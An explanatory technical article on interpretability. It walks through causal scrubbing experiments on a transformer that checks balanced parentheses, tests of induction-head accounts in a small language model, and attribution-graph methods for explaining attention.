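| 0b | The model's output is unrelated to the string | 4.30 ± 0.12 | 0% | 61% |
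| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compute the count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 88% | 88% |
| 1b | As 1a, with the stricter count test | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% | 91% |
| 2a | As 1b, specifying what heads 1.0 and 2.0 read | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |

Experiments 0a and 0b set the ends of the scale, with 0b as the shuffled-label baseline. Its 61% accuracy is expected by chance, because if 26% of strings are balanced, a shuffled label matches the original in 0.26² + 0.74², or about 61%, of cases. The loss of 4.30 comes almost entirely from the other 39%, where the average loss must be about 11. A loss of 11 corresponds to the model giving the shuffled label a probability of roughly 1 in 60,000.

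### The plain count test and a missing feature

Experiment 1a recovered 88% of the loss. The scrubbed model was biased toward answering "unbalanced", with an average loss of 1.31 on balanced reference strings and only 0.25 on unbalanced ones.

The cause was strings such as `)(()`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. It therefore passes the count test, and the hypothesis in 1a allows heads 1.0 and 2.0 to run on it when the reference string is balanced. But no balanced string begins with a closing parenthesis, and plots of head 2.0's influence showed that it pushed the model towards "unbalanced" on strings that do. Head 1.0 behaved similarly, so both heads seemed to respond to the first parenthesis as well as the count.

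In experiment 1b, Chan and colleagues therefore replaced the count test with the stricter version. This changes the permitted swaps in two ways. When the reference string is balanced, heads 1.0 and 2.0 can no longer run on strings like `)(()`, which should improve the loss if the new feature is right. When the reference string fails the stricter test, the two heads can now run on such strings even if the reference failed because it had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. This second change would make the loss worse if strings like `)(()` gave only weak evidence of imbalance. The researchers could not tell from the plots whether it would.

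After the revision, the loss fell from 1.31 to 0.65 on balanced strings and from 0.25 to 0.18 on unbalanced ones. Overall, loss recovered rose to 93%. The revision allowed new swaps as well as forbidding old ones, so the improvement is better evidence than it would be if the revision had only forbidden swaps.

Someone writing the algorithm from scratch would probably leave out the check on the first parenthesis, because it is redundant. If a string of *n* parentheses has equal numbers of each kind and starts with a closing one, the remaining *n* − 1 parentheses include all *n*/2 of the opening ones. So *p*₂ = *n*/(2(*n* − 1)), which is more than 0.5, and the string fails the horizon test anyway. The algorithm gives the same answers with or without the check, so comparing its answers with the model's cannot show that the model performs it. The check makes a difference only when the account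 has to specify which strings are interchangeable at a particular head.

However, the team's earlier work had already suggested, before the account was formalised, that the model checks the first parenthesis separately. The formal tests showed how much omitting this check had reduced the account's accuracy, as including it removed over 40% of the scrubbed loss.

Some other small transformers also check whether a string begins with an opening parenthesis. Li and colleagues trained their models on strings that either passed both the counting and the nesting rule or failed both, so either rule was enough for perfect accuracy. They then tested the models on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but wrong nesting. Most models consistently followed one of the two rules. A small third group accepted any of these strings that began with an opening parenthesis, although they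 all classified ordinary strings almost perfectly. Only one-layer models trained without weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) did this. Li and colleagues suspect that the check is left over from early in training, and that the model learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. Their models process strings from left to right and were trained on different data, so this doesn't confirm the result for Redwood's model, but it makes the idea that such a model would learn a check it doesn't need more believable.

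### Why 88% did not reveal the mistake

As Chan and colleagues point out, a researcher who had run only experiment 1a would have had little reason to suspect an error. A score of 88% could have come from a slightly wrong feature, a missing path, or a head that performs its function imperfectly, and the researcher could not have told which from the score alone.

The score was high because the plain and stricter count tests usually agree. As a rough illustration, if every string had 20 parentheses, with 26% of the strings balanced and the rest random unbalanced strings, the two tests would disagree on about 7% of strings. About one in six strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses would begin with a closing one. With a balanced reference string, neither head 1.0 nor head 2.0 would receive such a string in about two thirds of runs, so the mistake in the hypothesis would do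 no harm in those runs.

Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing hardly penalises confusing two features that usually agree. The practical remedy is to compare hypotheses. The change from 88% to 93% was informative because the two experiments differed in one feature, and the difference in loss was several times the sampling error. Chan and colleagues also recommend running pairs of experiments that differ only in whether the algorithm scrubs a particular component, then checking which substituted strings hurt performance most. In experiment 1a, these would be the strings that begin with a closing parenthesis.

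### Where the count result comes from

So far, the hypothesis has left the computation upstream of heads 1.0 and 2.0 unspecified. Experiment 2a adds the claim that both heads depend only on two pieces of information at position 1: the output of head 0.0, which carries the proportion *p*₁, and the embedding of the first parenthesis, which shows whether that parenthesis is open.

This claim permits many more swaps. If the string drawn for head 2.0 passes the stricter count test, the algorithm draws a second string that also passes and uses it for head 0.0's output. It then draws a third string for the embedding, which must start with an opening parenthesis but can have any number of closing ones. Head 2.0's other inputs, at position 1 and elsewhere, come from random strings. The algorithm does the same for head 1.0, with separate draws. Head 2.1 and the rest of the model get one string each,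 so each scrubbed run combines activations from ten different strings.

Loss recovered fell from 93% to 88%. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the more specific hypothesis explained somewhat less but was still a reasonable approximation.

The researchers also ran a control to check whether head 0.0 mattered on these paths. They replaced its output there with its output on a random string, so it gave heads 1.0 and 2.0 no information about the count. The model still recovered 84%.

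That figure makes the 88% considerably less impressive. Most of the score in 2a does not depend on the claim about head 0.0. Head 2.1 still runs on a string with the right horizon result, and it can catch most unbalanced strings on its own. In the illustration with 20 parentheses, about five in six unbalanced strings fail the horizon test. The high baseline also makes the control look better than it is, since a recovery of 84% corresponds to a loss of about 0.69 on a scale that runs up to 4.30.

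Comparing 2a with the results on either side of it gives a fairer test of the claim. The control, with no useful information from head 0.0, scored 84%. Experiment 1b, in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 ran intact on strings with the right result, scored 93%. Specifying what head 0.0 contributes gained about 4 of the 9 points between them. The drop to 84% is good evidence that the head supplies some of the information about the count, but more than half of the gap remains, so the hypothesis leaves out a good deal of what heads 1.0 and 2.0 use.

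Head 1.1 may be part of what the informal account misses. Some initial evidence suggests that this head detects certain failures of the horizon test and copies the information to position 1, where head 2.0 reads it. This would help explain why head 2.0 favoured "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that failed only the horizon test. Experiment 2a treats this path as unimportant and replaces its activations with ones from random strings, so any useful information it carries is lost.

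The experiment also tests head 0.0 only at position 1, where *p*₁ covers the entire string. The horizon test requires the proportion at every position, and whether head 0.0 supplies the right proportion depends on how it divides its attention between the parentheses before and after each position.

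## Why does assuming triangular attention cost accuracy?

The informal account assumes that head 0.0 has upper triangular attention, meaning that each position attends only to itself and later positions. In a grid with queries as rows and keys as columns, all the weight would fall on or above the diagonal. At position 3 of `(()())`, for example, the head would give a quarter of its weight to each of the last four parentheses.

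Assuming triangular attention makes the head easy to describe, but the assumption is slightly false because the real head gives some weight to earlier positions. This makes almost no difference to the account of the count test, but it lowers the loss recovered in the account of the horizon test by about 7 percentage points.

### From a triangle to a proportion

Head 0.0's output at position *i* is an average of vectors, one from each position, weighted by the attention in row *i*. Each vector is the value vector at that position multiplied by the head's output matrix. Chan and colleagues found that these vectors depend on the type of parenthesis but hardly on its position. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors for opening parentheses all have a similarity of at least 0.994 to their mean, **o**,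 and those for closing parentheses at least 0.995 to theirs, **c**. The two means point in nearly opposite directions, with a similarity of −0.995 (an angle of about 174 degrees).

If attention is perfectly triangular, a share *p*ᵢ of the weight at position *i* falls on opening parentheses and the remaining 1 − *p*ᵢ on closing ones. The output is therefore approximately

*p*ᵢ**o** + (1 − *p*ᵢ)**c** = (**o** + **c**)/2 + (2*p*ᵢ − 1)(**o** − **c**)/2.

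The term (**o** + **c**)/2 is the same for every string, so it carries no information about the parentheses. Chan and colleagues drop it and approximate the head's output by

*φ*(*p*ᵢ) = (2*p*ᵢ − 1)(**o** − **c**)/2.

All the information now lies along one direction, **o** − **c**. The coefficient 2*p*ᵢ − 1 runs from −1, when the rest of the string contains only closing parentheses, to 1, when it contains only opening ones. It is also the nesting depth at *i* with its sign reversed, divided by the number of parentheses from *i* onwards. A later layer could therefore run the horizon test at position *i* by checking the sign of the activation along this direction. (The derivation ignores attention to the start and end markers, which in practice makes no noticeable difference to the output.)

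The derivation holds only for queries at opening parentheses. In layer 0, an attention score depends only on the tokens and positions of the query and key. When the query is an opening parenthesis, the score is about the same whether the key is an opening or a closing one, so the weights depend only on the query's position and the length of the string. When the query is a closing parenthesis, the head might favour one type of key over the other, and the share of attention on opening parentheses would then differ from their proportion.

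Even with this restriction, a model could still catch every horizon failure using only the proportions at opening parentheses. When the string is read from the right, the depth falls only at these positions, so if it ever drops below zero, it first does so at one of them. The count test uses the proportion at position 1, where every balanced string has an opening parenthesis.

### Is one direction enough?

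Experiment 2b tests *φ* on the path that carries the count. It builds on experiment 2a, in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend on head 0.0's output at position 1 and on the first parenthesis. The researchers then rewrite head 0.0's output as *φ*(*p*₁) plus an error term. The algorithm still takes *φ*(*p*₁) from a string with the right result on the stricter count test, but takes the error term from a random string.

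Loss recovered stayed at 88% and classification accuracy at 87%. The loss was 0.53, compared with 0.55 in experiment 2a, a difference well within sampling error.

Sharma and colleagues deleted the directions that a probe had used to read depth. Experiment 2b instead keeps one direction of head 0.0's output and randomises the rest. The loss doesn't change, which suggests that this direction carries everything heads 1.0 and 2.0 need from head 0.0.

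However, experiment 2b couldn't have produced a large drop, because even a *φ* that carried no information should have raised the loss by only about 0.14, to the level of the control for 2a. Each measurement has a standard error of about 0.04, so the experiment could probably detect a useless *φ*, but not one that lost a quarter of the relevant information.

Experiment 2b also provides little evidence about whether the head computes the right proportion, because it checks only how the head encodes that proportion. As Chan and colleagues point out, if they had been wrong about which values of *p* the head outputs, the error would already have raised the loss in 2a.

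### What the attention pattern looks like

Because the weights at an opening parenthesis depend only on position and length, one grid can show the expected attention for every string of a given length. Chan and colleagues drew this grid for strings of 40 parentheses and found a pattern they call "quasi upper triangular". Unlike in a strictly upper triangular grid, positions before the query also received some weight, spread fairly evenly among them. The grid had other irregularities too, which the researchers suspect cause some of the model's mistakes.

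To describe it, they split a string of *n* parentheses at the query position *q*. The prefix contains the *q* − 1 parentheses before the query, and the suffix contains the query and everything after it. They assume that the head gives a total weight of *b* to the prefix and 1 − *b* to the suffix, and spreads each share evenly. The proportion that the head computes is then

*p*_adj = *b* · *p*_prefix + (1 − *b*) · *p*_suffix,

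where *p*_prefix and *p*_suffix are the proportions of opening parentheses in the two parts. The suffix proportion is the old *p* at that position, so setting *b* to zero recovers the exact triangle. The adjusted horizon test passes at a position if *p*_adj is at most 0.5 there.

The value of *b* depends on *q* and *n* but not on which parentheses the string contains. Chan and colleagues took the values from the head's attention pattern. They noted that *b* is zero at position 1, because there is no prefix, and that at every later position it is less than the prefix's share of the string, (*q* − 1)/*n*. A parenthesis in the suffix therefore always gets more weight than one in the prefix.

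The following examples use made-up values of *b* that satisfy this condition:

| String | Position | *b* | *p*_prefix | *p* (suffix) | *p*_adj | Plain horizon test | Adjusted horizon test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `)))))(` | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | fail | pass |
| `((((()` | 5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | pass | fail |
| `())(()` | 4 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.57 | fail | fail |

In `)))))(`, nothing closes the last parenthesis, so the plain test fails there. But 60% of the head's attention goes to the five closing parentheses before it, so the adjusted test misses the failure. In `((((()`, the last two parentheses match, so the plain test passes at position 5. The adjusted test fails there because attention to the four earlier opening parentheses pushes the adjusted proportion above one half. In `())(()`, the adjusted proportion is closer to 0.5 than the plain one, but both tests fail.

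### Why the adjusted account still gives the right answer

The two horizon tests disagree on the first two strings, but an algorithm that uses *p*_adj would still classify every string correctly. Both of those strings have unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so they fail the count test and the algorithm rejects them regardless of the horizon test's result. Chan and colleagues prove that the two horizon tests always agree on strings that pass the count test.

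At position 1, *b* is zero, so *p*_adj and *p* are the same number. For any later position *q*, the proportion in the whole string is a weighted average of the proportions in its two parts:

*p*₁ = ((*q* − 1)/*n*) · *p*_prefix + (1 − (*q* − 1)/*n*) · *p*_suffix.

The adjusted proportion averages the same two numbers but gives the prefix less weight. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

*p*_adj − *p*₁ = ((*q* − 1)/*n* − *b*) · (*p*_suffix − *p*_prefix).

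The first bracket is positive because *b* is less than (*q* − 1)/*n*. So *p*_adj exceeds *p*₁ exactly when *p*_suffix exceeds *p*_prefix.

Now suppose the string passes the count test, which means *p*₁ = 0.5. The proportions in the two parts average to 0.5, so the suffix has the higher proportion exactly when *p*_suffix is above 0.5. Therefore *p*_adj is above 0.5 exactly when *p*_suffix is, and the two tests give the same result at every position.

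The same algebra shows what attention to the prefix does to the signal on these strings:

*p*_adj − 0.5 = (1 − *bn*/(*q* − 1)) · (*p*_suffix − 0.5).

The factor in the first bracket is always greater than 0 and at most 1, so attention to earlier positions can weaken the evidence of a failure but never reverse it. In `())(()`, the factor is 0.4, which shrinks the excess over one half from 0.167 to 0.067. This helps explain how a model whose attention is not perfectly triangular can still be almost always right.

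The algorithm therefore gives the same answers after switching to *p*_adj. As with the check on the first parenthesis, the switch only changes which strings count as interchangeable inside the model.

### Splitting head 2.1's input by position

In experiment 1b, the algorithm ran head 2.1 on one intact string with the right horizon result. Experiment 3a adds the claim that the head uses the residual stream at each position *i* only to determine whether *p*ᵢ is at most 0.5. If so, the algorithm can take the residual stream at position *i* from any string with the same result at that position. It draws a separate string for each position, so head 2.1 can read from up to 40 unrelated strings at once.

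This experiment doesn't change the attention pattern that head 0.0 computes on each string. The assumption of triangular attention enters only through the definition of *p*ᵢ, which determines which strings the algorithm treats as equivalent at position *i*.

The researchers restricted the swaps in two ways. First, they required a string that supplies position *i* to contain at least *i* parentheses, which avoids unnatural inputs such as several end markers in a row. Second, they allowed swaps at the end marker only between strings with the same last parenthesis, which lowered the loss by about two standard errors. They added the second restriction because the residual stream at the end marker carries some information about the last parenthesis, which they discovered by replacing one position at a time and looking for patterns among the strings that caused a high loss.

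Loss recovered fell from 93% in experiment 1b to 77%, and the overall loss was 0.97. The scrubbed model answered "unbalanced" far too often, and its average loss on balanced reference strings was 3.61. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so they account for roughly 0.94 of the overall loss. The scrubbed model's loss on unbalanced strings was close to zero.

### How small errors add up

When the reference string is balanced, every position must come from a string that passes the horizon test at that position, but that string may be unbalanced for another reason. For example, if the reference is `(()())`, the algorithm may take position 5 from `((((()`, because its last two parentheses match. But if head 0.0 attends partly to the four opening parentheses before them, its output at position 5 can look like a horizon failure. Head 2.1 then receives evidence of imbalance that should be absent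 under the hypothesis.

One such error is enough to make a run's output wrong, because head 2.1 responds to a failure at any position. If each position has a 2% chance of carrying a stray signal of this kind, the chance of at least one in 40 independent draws is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. With a 1% chance per position, it is still about a third. A description of head 0.0 that is right 98% of the time can therefore give the wrong answer on more than half of the longest balanced strings.

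These errors do not affect the intact model in the same way. On a balanced string, every position comes from that string, and the two horizon tests agree at each one. The scrubbed model fails because it combines positions from strings on which the tests disagree. Its poor performance suggests that the account is wrong about what is interchangeable, not that the intact model mistakes balanced strings for unbalanced ones.

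This makes experiment 3a an especially strict test. Chan and colleagues say that even if the plain horizon result were most of what matters at each position, the scrubbed model would still usually answer "unbalanced". So a 16-point drop doesn't mean the description of each position is 16% wrong.

### What the adjusted proportion repairs

Experiment 3b repeats experiment 3a with *p*_adj in place of *p*. With the example's value of *b*, the adjusted test fails for `((((()` at position 5, so the algorithm can no longer use that string there for a balanced reference. Loss recovered rose from 77% to 84%, and the loss fell from 0.97 to 0.68. The improvement came from balanced reference strings, as expected if the new test removes false alarms.

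The strings that cause those false alarms pass the plain test at some position but fail the adjusted one, so their prefixes must contain a higher proportion of opening parentheses than their suffixes. The earlier equation then implies that *p*₁ is higher than *p*_adj, which is already above 0.5, so each string as a whole has too many opening parentheses and fails the horizon test at position 1. When the query is further along, attention to the prefix brings evidence of that failure to a position where the plain account predicts none.

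Strings like `)))))(` show the opposite error. Chan and colleagues found many strings that ended in an opening parenthesis, and so had a *p* of 1 at the last position, but on which head 2.1 gave no clear signal of imbalance. These often had many more closing parentheses than opening ones, and head 2.0 can still catch such strings because of the unequal counts. In their plots, head 2.1's effect on the output was much more clearly related to the highest value of *p*_adj in each string than to the highest value of *p*. But they attribute most of the improvement in experiment 3b to removing false alarms at single positions, not to these missed failures.

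The evidence for *p*_adj is fairly good. Like the revision in experiment 1b, it allows some new swaps and forbids some old ones. Chan and colleagues also took *b* from the attention pattern instead of choosing values that would raise the score. The 84% alone would be weak evidence, because a variant that kept the plain *p* reached the same figure for reasons they consider illegitimate.

But correcting the triangular assumption recovers less than half of the lost accuracy. Splitting head 2.1's input by position added 0.67 to the loss of experiment 1b, and *p*_adj removed 0.29 of that. Some of the remainder may come from irregularities in head 0.0's attention that an even spread over the prefix leaves out, or from queries at closing parentheses, where the derivation does not hold. Layer 1's attention heads could also move information about failures between positions, which changing the description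 of head 0.0 would not fix.

### Why the count path is unaffected

The count test uses head 0.0's output only at position 1. That position has no prefix, so *b* is zero and *p*_adj equals *p*. For that row of the grid, the triangular assumption requires only that the head spread its attention evenly over the whole string. The horizon test uses every position, and at all of them except position 1 the head can attend to earlier parentheses. A single stray signal can also flip the answer on the horizon path, whereas heads 1.0 and 2.0 each receive only one sample of head 0.0's output.

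Changing the horizon test in experiment 1b helps separate these two explanations. Using *p*_adj there did not significantly change the loss, which went from 0.30 to 0.33, although one might expect an improvement because the experiment also includes head 2.1.

In experiment 1b, head 2.1 runs on a single intact string. If that string passes the plain horizon test at every position, its *p*₁ is at most 0.5. The strings that cause false alarms all have a *p*₁ above 0.5, so none of them can pass at every position. The plain test causes false alarms only when the algorithm takes positions from different strings. The same simplification can therefore reduce the accuracy of a specific hypothesis without harming a broader one.

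Chan and colleagues had still expected a small gain in experiment 1b, because *p*_adj removes the missed failures. Those misses should matter when the reference string passes the stricter count test but fails the horizon test, since only head 2.1 is then supposed to detect the problem. If the algorithm runs head 2.1 on a string like `)))))(`, both parts of the scrubbed model may fail to signal imbalance. The researchers think the gain did not appear because few strings in the dataset pass the stricter count test but fail the horizon test.

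### Combining the two halves

Experiment 4 combines the refined accounts of both paths, using *φ* for the count and *p*_adj for the horizon test. Experiment 1b is included for comparison.

| Experiment | Hypothesis | Loss (± standard error) | Loss recovered | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1b | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compute the stricter count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% | 91% |
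| 2b | As 1b, with head 0.0's output at position 1 approximated by *φ* | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | As 1b, with head 2.1's input split by position, using *p* | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | As 3a, using *p*_adj | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 84% | 88% |
| 4 | 2b and 3b together | 1.22 ± 0.07 | 72% | 82% |

The losses in experiments 2b and 3b add up to 1.21, almost exactly the loss in experiment 4. Chan and colleagues describe the losses as roughly additive and conclude that small imprecisions built up as the hypothesis became more specific.

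The sum is somewhat misleading, though, because experiments 2b and 3b both start from 1b, so both include its loss of 0.30. The refinement in 2b added 0.23 to that loss, and the one in 3b added 0.38. If these increases were independent, experiment 4 would have a loss of about 0.91. Its actual loss is 0.31 higher, a difference of several standard errors. The two refinements together apparently increase the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. One possible reason is that an intact path can sometimes outweigh a wrong signal from the other, and experiment 4 leaves neither path intact.

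A loss of 1.22 is also much higher than the loss of about 0.57 that would result from ignoring the string and giving "balanced" a probability of 26% every time. The scrubbed model preserves some useful information, since its 82% accuracy beats the 74% from always answering "unbalanced". But it makes many of its mistakes with high confidence, which increases the loss.

### A ladder of descriptions

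Researchers can describe head 0.0's attention in increasing detail:

1. **The exact triangle.** The description has no fitted numbers, because the weights follow from the position and the length. With it, the account of the horizon path recovers 77%.
2. **The triangle with some attention to earlier positions.** This is the pattern behind *p*_adj, and the same account recovers 84%. It needs a value of *b* for every position after the first in strings of every length. For even lengths up to 40, that makes 400 values.
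3. **A separate weight for every pair of positions.** Chan and colleagues propose estimating the attention in this way but did not test it. By the same count, it would need about 11,000 numbers, even if it covered only queries at opening parentheses.
4. **The head itself.** Nothing is approximated, so there is no loss of accuracy, but there is no explanation of the attention pattern either.

*p*_adj is almost as easy to summarize in words as the exact triangle. "It attends mostly to later positions, and a little to earlier ones" is barely longer than the original sentence. But this summary leaves out how much attention goes to earlier positions. Predicting which strings are interchangeable requires the 400 values, which make the full description much longer. A simple formula for *b* might shorten the list considerably.

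Estimating a separate weight for every pair of positions would be a bigger change. The proof that *p*_adj preserves the right answers assumes that attention is even within the prefix and within the suffix. With uneven weights, the interpretation might misclassify some strings. That could make it a better explanation if the model misclassifies the same strings, and Chan and colleagues suggest that such an interpretation could help predict adversarial examples. They kept the more abstract interpretation because it was easier to understand.

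*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) replaced heads' attention patterns in language models with the output of short Python programs. Here too, the better a program matched a head's pattern, the less the replacement raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error based on log loss. In the parenthesis checker, the loss in accuracy also depends on how later heads use the output. The same triangular pattern works well at position 1 but badly when head 2.1 combines 40 positions.

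## Do simple descriptions of attention heads hold up in language models?

In the language models that researchers have tested, a one-sentence description of an attention head usually captures some, but not all, of what the head contributes. Much of what it misses is attention that changes with the text. Induction heads are a good first example because researchers had agreed on an account of them before anyone tested it with causal scrubbing.

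Chan and colleagues ran that test in 2022 on a small language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. The model predicts ordinary web text, a task whose full algorithm nobody can write down, unlike checking for balanced parentheses.

### The standard account as three claims

One example is a passage about the Dursleys, the family in *Harry Potter*. The model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If the text breaks off after a second "Durs", the next token should be "ley". In the standard account, a previous-token head in layer 0 marks the first "ley" as following "urs", and an induction head in layer 1 uses that mark to find and copy "ley".

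The researchers rewrote this story as claims about the three inputs to an induction head:

- The query at the second "urs" depends only on that token's embedding.
- The key at the first "ley" depends only on the output of the previous-token head.
- The value at the first "ley" depends only on that token's embedding, with nothing from layer 0.

The claim about keys also covers the previous-token label itself, so the algorithm makes the swaps described earlier for that label.

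The researchers found the heads by looking at attention grids. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 looked like induction heads. Head 0.0 mostly attended to the previous token, but it sometimes attended to the current token or gave substantial weight to the marker at the start of the text.

These claims specify which paths carry information but not which feature those paths carry, so they are less specific than the claims about the parenthesis checker, which also specified features.

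### The data and the scale

Induction helps much more after some tokens than after others, so the researchers kept only texts that end in a token from a chosen list. To build the list, they compared two simple predictors of the token that follows each token A. The first used only how often each token follows A in the whole corpus. The second started from the same statistics but raised the probability of B each time B had followed A earlier in the text, and lowered it each time another token had followed A. They added A to the list if the second predictor did better than the first by at least a small margin.

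Chan and colleagues did not check whether induction gave the right answer in each text, so the data include cases where it fails. Their list of tokens still favours induction, and they report that the same hypotheses recover less of the loss when they use all tokens.

The model's loss on the selected texts was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads ran on unrelated text. These losses set the ends of the scale, so 100% represents the 0.053 reduction in loss that the induction heads contribute, not the model's whole performance. The researchers paired each text with one unrelated text and kept the same pairs in every experiment, which reduces the noise in small differences between hypotheses.

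### What the first account left out

Tested separately, the claim about values recovered 90% of the loss, the claim about keys 79% and the claim about queries only 51%. All three together recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers had asked some of Olsson's co-authors on the original induction-head study to guess the result, and their guesses were roughly in the right range, which suggests that specialists already knew the standard account was incomplete.

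Chan and colleagues then revised the hypothesis several times. The last column multiplies the three separate scores.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three together | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| 1. Adds the average attention of all layer-0 heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| 2. Also lets queries and keys use the last three positions | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
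| 3. Also leaves four layer-0 heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
| 4. As 2, but treats three heads as attending only to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| 5. As 4, with exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | 88% |

Many layer-0 heads pay some attention to the current token at every position. This changes the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads may have adapted to this change during training. The first refinement therefore includes the layer-0 heads' contributions but takes their attention patterns from unrelated text. This preserves their typical attention while removing any adjustment to the current text.

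The second refinement allows for longer matches. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" match their earlier copies, and an induction head might respond more strongly to two matching tokens than to one. Chan and colleagues tried several sets of recent positions, and the last three positions were the smallest set that captured nearly all of the effect.

The third refinement reaches 91%, but half of the heads in layer 0 now run on the real text with no swaps on the query and key paths, which makes a high score much easier to get. The researchers were happy with the score but not with how little the hypothesis claimed, so they looked for a way to test some of those heads again.

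### Small errors multiply

In every row of the table, the joint score is within about one percentage point of the product of the three separate scores. A plausible explanation is that an induction head helps only when its query, key and value are all usable. If each inaccurate claim spoils the result on some fraction of the texts, independently of the others, then the fraction unaffected by any of them is the product of the fractions unaffected by each.

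If the preserved fractions multiply, three claims that each preserve 95% of the benefit would preserve 86% together, and ten would preserve 60%. An explanation can therefore predict a model poorly even though no part of it is badly wrong. Losses don't always combine this way. In the parenthesis checker, the two refinements together lose more than the sum of their separate losses. Still, the possibility of compounding is a reason to distrust an account whose parts have only passed their tests one at a time.

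### When a wrong pattern gives the right output

Three of the exempted heads (0.1, 0.2 and 0.5) often attend to every copy of the current token. For example, at the last "Democratic" in one text, head 0.2 attended to all the copies of "Democratic". This is a problem for the first two refinements because the copies are in different places in an unrelated text, so a swapped attention pattern directs the head to words unrelated to the current one.

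In the fourth refinement, Chan and colleagues describe these heads as if each position attended only to itself. They call this identity attention because the grid would be an identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. As with the triangular approximation, they take the error term from the unrelated text.

This can be a badly wrong description of the attention pattern. Suppose "Democratic" appears four times and the head gives each copy a weight of 0.25, while identity attention gives the last copy a weight of 1. Hayes and colleagues score the match between two patterns from 0 to 1 by adding up the smaller of the two weights at each position and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. This row scores 0.25/1.75, or about 0.14.

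Yet the head's output is exactly right. A layer-0 head in this model computes its value vectors from the token alone, because the model adds positional information to queries and keys but not to values. All four copies therefore have the same value vector *v*, and 4 × 0.25*v* is *v*. Any other division of attention among the copies would give the same output.

With identity attention, the queries recovered 97%, compared with 98% when the heads ran intact and 87% when their patterns came from unrelated text. The joint score dropped from 91% to 86% because the fourth hypothesis goes back to the second one's stricter treatment of the keys, which lowers the keys' score from 97% to 91%.

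Whether a simplification of attention is harmless therefore depends on what the ignored positions would have contributed. In the parenthesis checker, head 0.0's attention to earlier parentheses did change its output.

Identity attention is also an incomplete description of these heads. From the token "GOP", head 0.2 also attends to "Democratic" and "Party", which have different value vectors. The 97% figure shows only that such departures matter little for induction on the selected texts. In a model whose value vectors include positional information, even exact copies of a token would not be fully interchangeable.

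The previous-token head's departures from its simple description matter more. Some apostrophes take up two tokens, and in "I've" the head skips both to attend from "ve" to "I". The fifth refinement sorts positions into typical and atypical, and allows swaps of the attention pattern only between positions of the same kind. A position is atypical if the token before it is "a", "an" or part of certain quotation marks, or if the current token is "to" or a full stop.

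This raised the score for keys from 91% to 94%. The improvement shows that the exceptions matter, but the rule is too crude to describe them correctly, because the head does different things in different atypical cases, as Chan and colleagues point out. Even in a model with only 16 heads, the label "attends to the previous token" already needs a list of special cases.

### Attribution graphs freeze the attention

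Analyzing heads by hand is impractical in a model with thousands of them. Several groups have instead described attention in terms of features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input.

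In March 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which use transcoders to trace how a model responds to one prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the output to be explained. Each edge gives the linear effect of one node on another. Attention makes these effects difficult to isolate because changing a feature can also change where later heads attend, so the researchers record the attention patterns on the prompt and hold them fixed.

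The resulting replacement model reproduces the original exactly on that prompt because whatever the transcoders fail to capture goes into error nodes, which are added back (review: *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). The exact match is therefore no evidence for the explanation. An attribution graph keeps the error term from the same prompt, whereas causal scrubbing takes it from another input.

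Researchers measure how much a graph depends on its error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of influence from the tokens to the output that passes through no error nodes. In its comparison of four transcoder designs on 100 prompts, the best design scored 0.04 higher than a layer-by-layer one. The score doesn't account for frozen attention, so a graph could avoid error nodes almost entirely and still not explain why any head attended where it did.

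Reconstructing activations well doesn't guarantee good predictions either, because a readable component can reproduce most of an activation but miss the part that later layers use. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures reconstruction and predictions separately. Transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs about as well as some sparsified versions of the models' own neurons, but models built from the transcoders made predictions that differed substantially more from the original models' predictions.

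### Breaking attention scores into features

For many prompts, the frozen attention patterns are the part that needs explaining. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. This edge indicates that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but the graph doesn't explain why it attended there rather than elsewhere.

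Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting the attention score for each query and key into terms. The score is **x**ᵀ*W***y**, where **x** and **y** are the residual streams at the query and key positions and *W* combines the head's query and key matrices. They write **x** and **y** each as a sum of features, a constant bias and an error, then multiply out to get one term for every pair of parts. With 50 active features at each position, this gives 2,500 terms for feature pairs and 204 that involve a bias or an error.

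They also need to know which heads carry each edge of the graph. If features are several layers apart, there are far too many routes to list. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information crossing five layers can pass through one of the 12 heads or none in each layer, which gives 13⁵, or about 370,000, routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by describing the residual stream with a new set of features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. Two alternatives produced graphs dominated by error nodes. With the method they chose, however, effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

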